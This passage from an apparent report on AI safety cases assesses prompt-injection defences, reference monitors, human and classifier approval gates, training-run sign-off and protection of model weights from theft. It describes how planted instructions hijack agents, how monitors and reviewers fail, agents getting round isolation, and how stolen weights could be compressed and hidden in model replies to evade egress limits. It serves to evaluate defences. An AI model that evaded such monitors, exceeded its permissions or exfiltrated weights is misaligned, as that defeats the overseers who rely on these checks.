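Under the strictest monitor, both models kept proposing the attacker's calls, but few got through. Those that did all came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report on pressure and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The episodes work out at 12 per task, and the smaller model wrote the false report in 2 of them and the larger one in all 12. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the set of attacks that can pass stays the same across models, but how often they pass depends on the model. A safety case should use this claim, which is narrower than the one about susceptibility.

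On the larger model, the detector did better than the monitor and stopped every attack. This contradicts the simulation, which assumed that such defences weaken under repeated attacks. But the attacks on real models were fixed texts that nobody had optimised against the detector. Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

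The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The strictest monitor allowed exactly the actions that the judging program counted as authorised, so its near-perfect score was partly guaranteed by the setup. A second simulation agreed with the first on most points, but the two shared design assumptions, and the paper says the second is not independent evidence. The two real models are small and from an older generation. The results are best read as a demonstration of how the argument works, and they are weak evidence of how a frontier model would behave behind the same monitor.

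### Approval requests and reviewer fatigue

The approval experiments were also simulations, in which a fresh reviewer catches 90% of unauthorised calls. This share falls as the reviewer handles more harmless requests per task, and each earlier attempt or request multiplies it by 0.93. When human approval was the only barrier, there were 0.6 harmless requests per task. At that rate, the formula gives a catch rate of about 74% for a first attempt and 36% after ten earlier attempts. The chance of stopping ten attempts in a row is then about 0.2%.

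A compromised model that repeatedly requested approval got a severe action approved in every simulated episode. Even with fatigue and the effect of repetition switched off, it succeeded in 93% of episodes, because a small chance of error on each request adds up over many requests. Automatically denying every request after the first in each episode cut the success rate to 17%, but also lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by about four percentage points.

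Human approval was more useful behind the strictest monitor, but its effect depended on what triggered the request. Requiring approval for the most severe calls changed nothing, because the monitor had already blocked every unauthorised one. Also requiring it for ordinary writes and emails after the agent had read untrusted material reduced the compromised model's success rate from 23% to 9%. Unlike the monitor, a person can notice that a permitted report is false. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error, and real reviewers may approve requests without checking them.

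### CaMeL and the cost in completed tasks

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, an early demonstration that a system could enforce such rules and still do useful work. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot change the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against a policy. In the email example, the program would read the vendor's document, summarise it and send the summary to the user. The planted line could corrupt the summary, but it could not add a step that opens the confidential file.

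Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. An undefended system solved 84%. Later tests found a larger gap. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed an average of 25% of harmless tasks, against 59% for undefended agents.

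Many of the failures came from the programs. With one model, 68% of episodes ended without a program that would run. Writing one is hard partly because the first model has to specify how to handle each tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that a full description of every tool's output format had to be added in advance, and describes this as a modest one-time job. CaMeL also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, the median task took 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

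Security therefore changed little from one model to another, while usefulness changed a great deal. Losing usefulness rather than security is a good way for a safeguard to fail, but it depends on who writes the rules. In CaMeL, the model writes the program and people write the policy. Progent, another system that Xu and colleagues tested, had the agent's own model write the policy, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3% on the smallest model to 14% on the largest, because larger models followed planted instructions more often and did not write policies good enough to compensate. Even if a monitor is fixed code, a policy written by the agent's model counts as part of that model under the replacement test.

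Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, derives its policy by fixed rules from the tools' technical descriptions. It permits a write only if the user has stated every recipient, amount and destination, either in the request or in a later confirmation. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. Under attack, agents using CapLite completed 29% of tasks, compared with 50% for undefended agents.

### What AgentCap and FORGE guarantee

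An agent normally holds its access rights for a whole session. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) introduces AgentCap, a system that instead grants them call by call, as signed tokens. Before issuing a token, a policy engine checks seven conditions, including that the agent has completed any required earlier steps and that protected details, such as a payment's recipient, do not come solely from untrusted content. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. An agent can pass a permission to another agent, but only for the same action on the same resource, and never with a longer lifetime or a larger budget.

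AgentCap thus guarantees that no call runs without a valid permission under the policy, and that agents cannot enlarge their authority by delegating to one another. FORGE guarantees that no action runs if the policy denies it based on the recorded history, which suits rules about sequence and influence. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to stop a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. The guarantee requires complete mediation. It also requires faithful observation, meaning that the recorded history is accurate and includes everything the policy needs.

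Neither system guarantees that the policy is right, and both can leave the safety case dependent on a model's behaviour. AgentCap checks the declared purpose of each call against a list, but the agent's model declares that purpose. FORGE lets policy authors call a trained classifier within a rule, and the verdict then depends on the classifier. It can also use a language model to translate a policy from ordinary language, a step for which Palumbo and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

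On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap reduced successful attacks from 46% to 5%. FORGE reduced them from 14% to 0.9% when combined with a defence that repeats the user's request. The starting rates are too different to judge from the final rates which system is better.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao traced AgentCap's remaining failures to three causes. In some, the attacker wanted only a particular answer in text, which a check on tool calls does not cover. In others, the policy had left an argument unprotected or had failed to label a source as untrusted. They then ran GPT-5.4 under the same frozen policy, and no attack succeeded. The policy still had the same gaps, so the improvement came from GPT-5.4's behaviour or, because they ran each condition only once, from chance. A safety case that cited this result as evidence about the monitor would rest on an unstated claim about the model's behaviour.

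### Policies that are too loose, too tight or hard to write

An incomplete policy weakens the monitor roughly in proportion to what is missing. When Aljumaily and colleagues deleted rules at random in a simulation, the average harm from a compromised model behind the strictest monitor rose from 0.69 out of 10 with the full policy to 1.62 with 80% of the rules and 3.21 with 60%. Software can easily find some errors in a policy, but it can't detect a rule that nobody thought to write. AgentCap's policy analyser found that one customer-service policy contained a permission to delete customers that no agent could ever obtain, because two rules conflicted.

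General-purpose agents make this harder because the right policy changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change. By then the agent has read text that outsiders may have written, and that text could mislead a model that works out the new policy from the conversation. Starting afresh avoids this risk, but the agent loses what it has learned.

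Tight policies block legitimate work, though better rules can recover much of the loss. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed 84% of harmless AgentDojo tasks with the repeated-request defence alone. A policy that forbade consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted reduced this to 33%. A more discriminating policy, which checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from, allowed 63% and let through about as few attacks as the stricter one.

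AgentDojo may also overstate how well these systems work. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks whose steps depend more on what the agent finds along the way. Defences built on GPT-4o lost much of their usefulness on these tasks, and the paper attributes their very low attack success rates largely to excessive blocking. Attack success rates should therefore be read alongside task completion rates, since an agent that did nothing would also stop every attack.

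Blocking a tool call can occasionally help an agent complete its task. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average share of tasks completed from 75% to 82%, because agents that tried to break a business rule received an explanation and corrected themselves.

Fixed rules are hardest to apply when an agent operates a computer through its screen. "Send this text to this address" has a clear meaning, but "click at this point" could log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one remedy, enforcing the policy on the web requests that a browser sends, since these reveal what the click did. This approach doesn't cover desktop programs, which have no equivalent layer to intercept.

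In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to computer use by having a model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on a computer-use benchmark. An attacker could not add steps to the plan, but could deceive the model that reads the screen into taking the wrong branch, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this attack to be probabilistic. They also left out CaMeL's usual policy checks on data, because those checks need tools with a fixed meaning.

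### Whether a more capable model makes permitted actions more dangerous

The proof behind a reference monitor covers every action a model could propose, so it remains valid for a more capable model. The permitted actions also remain the same, but the amount of harm they do can change.

Free text is the clearest example. CapLite fixes who receives an email but leaves the wording to the model, and a more persuasive model can do more damage with the same permitted email. Aljumaily and colleagues' study assigns harm scores by tool, regardless of content, so a false report scores 3 out of 10 whether it concerns a lunch menu or the pressure in a pipeline. The average of 0.69 for the strictest monitor depends on this scoring method.

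A capable model could also cause harm by combining permitted actions. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume a superhuman adversary that knows all the rules and divides a harmful plan into steps that look harmless. For example, it might make several transfers that each fall below a limit. A rule about the running total would stop this if the policy's author had foreseen it. Wu and colleagues report that their monitor, which checks each action against formal safety rules, stopped every attack in two scenarios, but this is weak evidence that it would stop a superhuman adversary. They also assume that the adversary cannot alter the rules or bypass the monitor.

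That assumption becomes harder to justify as models improve. In July, OpenAI's agents got round their isolation through shared infrastructure. Aljumaily and colleagues' results suggest that weak models are a poor test of a monitor. In their simulation, the naive and hardened argument checks performed equally well until the attacker began trying variants of its calls. The adaptive attacker beat the naive checks in 85% of campaigns and the hardened ones in 31%. The two real models did not vary their calls, and the two sets of checks performed similarly against them. A developer who had tested only with those models could have installed the naive checks without noticing their weakness.

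There is no good experimental evidence yet on how far a capable model could misuse its permissions. The tests measure whether models follow planted instructions, with mixed results for more capable models. Larger Qwen3 models were easier to hijack than smaller ones, while GPT-5.4 was harder to hijack than GPT-4o. None of the tests involved a capable model looking for harmful uses of its permissions on its own initiative.

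A developer can reduce the problem by permitting only actions whose worst outcome is tolerable, whoever chooses them. Aljumaily and colleagues recommend numerical limits on what an agent may do to industrial equipment. If every valve setting between two limits is safe, any model can safely choose one. Someone must still check whether moving the valve rapidly back and forth could damage the plant and, if so, limit the rate of change too. Nobody knows how to write a comparable limit for the body of an email.

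## Human approval of agent actions and training runs

When no one can write a rule that separates safe actions from harmful ones, developers often leave the decision to a person. Coding agents do this with a permission prompt, which blocks a command until the user approves it. OpenAI has proposed a similar check for training runs, which senior managers would have to approve.

A human approval gate supports two claims in a safety case. The first, that no action runs without approval, is a configuration claim and still holds when the model changes. The second, that the approver will notice a bad action, is a sufficiency claim. It depends on how many actions the model proposes, how fast they arrive and how well a person can judge them, all of which can change with a new model.

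### Permission prompts in coding agents

Users of Claude Code approve nearly everything it asks for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

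Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because the agent can put any code in a script and run it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

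In those sessions, the claim that no action runs without approval is false. A company that wants to use the claim needs evidence that its staff cannot switch the prompts off or write rules broad enough to avoid them. It also has to watch for changes to its supplier's default settings. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces most of the user's approvals, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Companies that had fixed their own default kept it. For any others, a safety case based on the claim that a person approved every command would have become false with no change to the model.

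*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a decision. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

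### Whether reviewers notice a dangerous command

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Aljumaily and colleagues, by comparison, assumed in their simulations that a fresh reviewer would catch 90%.

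The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that replaces these prompts. Even so, the true figure would have to be several times higher before a safety case could rely on it.

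Reviewers of finished code show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The study attributes the rise to habit under a growing workload. It does not show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes, and some reviewers may have correctly learned which changes they could trust.

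Developers' accounts support the workload explanation. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that time pressure, fatigue or too much information led them to give up reviewing what their agents did. Repeated approval may therefore be weak evidence of whether they trust the agent.

Careful code review afterwards cannot make up for a careless approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may leave no trace in the code it produces. If the agent uploads a password file while fixing a bug, the fix can still look perfect. The same paper cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of checking each step, which is reasonable for actions they can stop or undo in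 time.

Better approval prompts might help. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be reversed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a prompt that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence, since steps that each look acceptable can together form a harmful plan.

### One reviewer and a faster agent

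Suppose a reviewer can carefully check 20 actions an hour. A careful check catches 90% of harmful actions, and a glance, which takes almost no time, catches 10%. A company's agent proposes 20 actions an hour, of which one in 100 is harmful. The company then installs a new model that works ten times as fast, so the agent proposes 200 actions an hour. The reviewer still checks 20 carefully and approves the other 180 after a glance.

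| Agent | Actions per hour | Harmful | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| New model, equally error-prone | 200 | 2 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| New model, a tenth as error-prone | 200 | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.164 |

The reviewer's overall catch rate drops from 90% with the old model to 18% with the new one. If the two models are equally error-prone, the rate at which harmful actions get through rises from one every 50 hours to more than one every hour. Even if the new model makes a tenth as many errors per action, about eight times as many harmful actions get through as with the old model. In all three cases, a person has approved every action that gets through, so the approval log would look in order.

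The company could make the agent wait until the reviewer is free. This is a rate limit, which works with any model but gives up all the extra speed. Hiring nine more reviewers would also work but would cost money.

More often, developers reduce the number of approval prompts. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code can read files without a check and can edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets the user undo changes. The configuration claim is then "no action outside this list runs without approval", and someone has to show that every action on the list is harmless enough.

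None of these remedies helps if the actions become harder to judge. A more capable model may write commands that the reviewer cannot follow in three minutes, or even in thirty. The 90% figure for a careful check came from one person reading one model's commands, so the company would need to measure it again. The reviewer also has to know what a refusal achieves, because an agent that cannot run one command may try to get the same result with another.

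### A classifier in the approver's place

In auto mode, a classifier, itself a language model, checks most commands that could do real damage. Anthropic built the first version on its Sonnet 4.6 model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve an action it should block. To defend against prompt injection, it also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read. The classifier flags anything suspicious in a quick first pass, then reasons about the flagged actions in a slower second pass.

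The case for replacing a human reviewer with a classifier is strong if the reviewer is a typical user. The classifier in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. If a company has never measured how often its reviewers catch anything, the switch also adds evidence to the safety case, because a developer can run a classifier on thousands of test cases overnight.

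Keeping the typical user as a second check would have added little. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. The testers would have refused about 16 if their failures had been independent of the classifier's. The failures were correlated, as in the software experiments that Littlewood and Rushby describe.

The classifier compares much less well with a careful reviewer. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) knows whether that includes overwriting the project's history, while the classifier can only infer it. Some of the 52 actions were in the set because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do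 catch such actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who check every action carefully.

Anthropic's other evidence for the classifier is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test of planted instructions, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance.

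With a classifier as approver, the gate keeps its place in the argument. An engineer can still confirm that every command outside the permitted list goes to the classifier before it runs. The claim that the approver will notice a bad action, however, is now a claim about a trained model, and the replacement test applies to it twice:

- If the company replaces the agent, the classifier has to judge actions unlike those in its tests, and the sufficiency claim reopens.
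- If the supplier replaces or retrains the classifier, the measured catch rate belongs to a system that is no longer in use.

The second kind of change is frequent. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A safety case would therefore have to specify which version of the classifier its figures describe. An agent and a classifier from the same developer may also share blind spots, and hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier does not remove them.

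Ordinary software still provides some protection. Claude Code returns control to the user after the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it stops if no user is available. This limits how long an agent can keep probing, but actions the classifier allows don't count toward either limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments, where a harmful action that the classifier misses can do less damage. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

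### Sign-off on training runs

A company starts few frontier training runs, so the people who approve them don't face hundreds of prompts a day. Under guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, several senior managers would review the safety case for a run, and each could veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists them as the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account.

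The claim that no run starts without these approvals is a claim about configuration, and software can help to enforce it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service at OpenAI from which the software running each model must get permission before producing any output. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. An auditor could submit a job without one and see whether it runs, but this test would not show whether the approved cases were any good.

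Three managers' vetoes also give less protection than three independent checks would. If each manager would spot a flawed safety case half the time, and they judged independently, one flawed case in eight would get past all three. But they read the same document, work for the same company and know the same release schedule. If they all rely on one mistaken test result, the chance is closer to one in two. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, proposes extending the veto to the board and to technical staff so that it is not confined to one level of management. The guidelines do provide for "pre-mortems", in which people argue in advance for how the run could go wrong.

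Personal accountability gives managers a reason to take the review seriously. It also gives them a reason to call an incident minor, so someone outside the team should decide which incidents count. thezvi wants attempts to count even when a safeguard blocks them. Otherwise a manager whose model tried to escape and was blocked would have the same record as one whose model never tried.

The approvers also have to judge a model that does not exist yet, because training will change it after they sign off. Repeating the review helps. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

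### Automatic pauses

The guidelines rely on alerts between reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training run should pause automatically. Permission prompts already work this way, since a command waits until someone answers, but training runs continue by default. Engineers can test the proposed rule by sending a false alert at three in the morning, whichever model is in training.

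If a rule pauses a training run only when nobody responds to an alert, an engineer can acknowledge the alert in a second and the run will continue while somebody works out what happened. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a September incident, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it, while the run was still going. Such a rule would probably not have stopped that run.

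Under OpenAI's August rule, the 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false positive still applies after someone acknowledges the alert. Help Net Security reported that the company also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone has to stop it. An automatic pause on each alert would be quicker but would interrupt training for every false alarm. It can also fail, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports happened with a "kill switch" at OpenAI.

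Trained models also determine which events reach a person. Business Today reports that when activation classifiers in OpenAI's system flag something, other models examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions. Investigative agents then read the full record to determine whether a human should intervene. The time limit on an alert still applies if the model changes, but OpenAI would have to retest whether its monitors raise the alert.

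## Protecting model weights from theft

The safeguards described so far work only on computers the developer controls, so a safety case that relies on them also needs the claim that nobody can steal the model's weights.

The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes of storage. According to RAND (2024), training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, whereas running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but might be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

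A stolen copy would still have its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that further training would probably remove such safeguards easily.

Anthropic offers its model Mythos 5 only to invited users because of its hacking ability. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Fable 5, has exactly the same weights but more classifiers restricting what it does. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5.

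Theft is also harder to undo than other kinds of unauthorised access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to another powerful model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. Nobody had taken the weights, but if someone had, Anthropic could not have cut off their access by cancelling a key.

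### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 security and AI experts and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
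| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Approval by more than one person, restricted software for using the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Output limits enforced by hardware, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

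Each level has a definition, which specifies the attacker, and a benchmark, which lists the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum. An auditor can check a system's configuration against the benchmark, but saying that the system meets the definition is a claim that its measures are sufficient against that attacker. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the top of the scale. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

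The lists are long because there are many ways to steal a file. RAND counted 38, including bribery, break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Encrypting the main copy of the weights, for example, is of little use if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

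By 2026, people were asking developers to meet the higher levels, but few developers had firmly committed to doing so. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, in February. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, including one on a RAND security level. A safety case could not cite the recommendation as a safeguard, because it doesn't show that any company has reached SL4.

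OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logging, and sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default. These resemble measures on RAND's lists, but the document does not refer to the levels or specify which attackers the measures should stop.

Work on SL5 is at an earlier stage. An essay published by the think tank IFP, by some of the people who worked on the RAND report, proposes a national "sprint" to reach SL5. A first revision of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has also appeared.

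### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed accounts of how a developer protects its weights. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The security part of ASL-3 added more than 100 controls.

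These controls support the claim that Anthropic is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The claim covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with similar resources. The attackers covered are roughly those of RAND's SL3, except that Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic (2026) records that the company widened this exclusion in the month it released Opus 4. Until then, the exclusion had applied only to highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

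Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An auditor can test this by requesting access without a second person's approval or by trying a permission after it should have expired, and neither test involves the model.

Two-party control makes it harder to reach the weights through one stolen account, but two colleagues could collude, or one could persuade the other with a plausible reason. The people best placed to do this are those allowed to request access, and the ASL-3 claim does not cover them. Two-party control also does not stop an attacker who exploits a software flaw instead of requesting access.

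An egress limit caps how much data may leave the protected network in a given time, so that an attacker who has already broken in still has trouble getting a very large file out. In 2025, Anthropic said it had such a limit in place but did not yet claim that it was sufficient. It called the limit preliminary and experimental, and expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. It also reported an immediate benefit, because imposing the limit forced its engineers to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

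One ASL-3 measure is partly a learned safeguard. Anthropic requires extra review of some code changes in the repositories that hold its weights and security systems, and it uses Claude to help review the routine ones, especially in less sensitive files. Whenever Anthropic replaces the version of Claude it uses for this, it has to check again what the reviewer misses, as with the classifier in auto mode.

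thezvi reports that the 2026 policy keeps the ASL-3 measures for Anthropic's models and now requires protection against insider threats. Anthropic updated the policy three more times by the end of May, and its summaries of those updates mention no change to weight security.

### How long a theft would take

An egress limit is attractive because it does not depend on how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The developer argues that stealing the model would take so long that somebody would notice, or the model would be obsolete before the thief had all of it.

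Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, the limit is one gigabyte a day, and the thief can use all of it. The theft then takes 1,000 days. If the company's monitoring has a 1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, a theft that takes T days has a 0.99ᵀ probability of going undetected.

| Weights | Compression | Days needed | Chance of avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
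| 1 terabyte | Fourfold | 250 | 8% |
| 1 terabyte | 16-fold | 63 | 53% |
| 100 gigabytes | None | 100 | 37% |
| 100 gigabytes | Fourfold | 25 | 78% |
| 100 gigabytes | 16-fold | 6 | 94% |

The limit is the same in every row, and an engineer who tested it would get the same result each time. But the claim that a theft would take too long is convincing in the first row and false in the last. If a thief can compress a terabyte of weights 16-fold, the company would have to lower its limit to about 63 megabytes a day for the theft to take 1,000 days again.

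Developers already commonly compress models fourfold to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed models must still answer customers quickly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that a thief could compress the weights much further, because the thief needs only a file that can be turned back into a good model later, with some effort.

Brown and colleagues' method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model a little more to repair the damage from compression. On Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, the method got down to 1.15 bits per weight and lost only 1.6% of accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Brown and colleagues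 call this 16-fold compression, although from the usual 16 bits it is about 14-fold. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The same amount of training on random weights produced a model that did no better than chance, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

They also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might compress 160-fold. This estimate is much more speculative, because it is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and they did not rebuild a working model at that size. The direct evidence comes from small models. Even so, a safety case ought to assume the best compression a thief could plausibly achieve, which may be far better than what the company uses.

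A public service also has to send its customers their answers, which makes a low limit difficult. In one of Brown and colleagues' scenarios, the average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 5,000 words. At six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes, so a limit of one gigabyte a day would serve about 33,000 users. A service with a million users would need 30 gigabytes a day, and a thief who could use all of it would have the whole terabyte in about a month, even without compression.

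Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the company also inspects outgoing traffic and blocks anything that doesn't look like a normal response. The thief has to open fake accounts and hide pieces of the weights inside the model's replies to them. The time needed in days is then

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights, c is how many times smaller compression makes them, E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data.

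With 1,000 fake accounts, a tenth of each reply available to carry stolen data, and 16-fold compression, stealing a terabyte through text would take about 57 years. If each user also received half an hour of speech a day at 64 kilobits a second, the theft would take about six weeks. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that launching a voice product could make the sufficiency claim false without any change to the model or the attacker. The 57-year estimate also depends on the inspection, because a thief who could get raw data past it could steal the terabyte through text in a month or less.

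This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A research server with a few dozen users can have a much lower limit than a popular video service.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a way to keep limits low while serving many users. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company could put its strongest model behind a very strict limit. That model would send only short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full response.

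Brown and colleagues tested other defences, including making weights harder to compress and changing them periodically. They preferred a forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. It requires few resources and is reasonably robust. A watermark helps trace a theft after it has happened, so it supports a different claim from the egress limit and can't replace that limit.

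### What changes when the model changes

Most of the configuration evidence still applies when the model changes. The rules for encryption keys, the second approval, the expiry of permissions and the cap on traffic all cover a new file in the same store. The company mainly has to confirm that the new weights, including copies made during training and copies at cloud partners, are in that store. The cap must also limit the combined traffic from all the copies, because a thief who had broken into ten sites, each with a limit of one gigabyte a day, could take ten gigabytes a day.

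The sufficiency claim is less likely to stay true. RAND assumed that frontier models were large and would keep growing, which would make theft easier to prevent. A developer that replaces a large model with a smaller one of equal ability loses some of that protection, as the lower half of the table shows.

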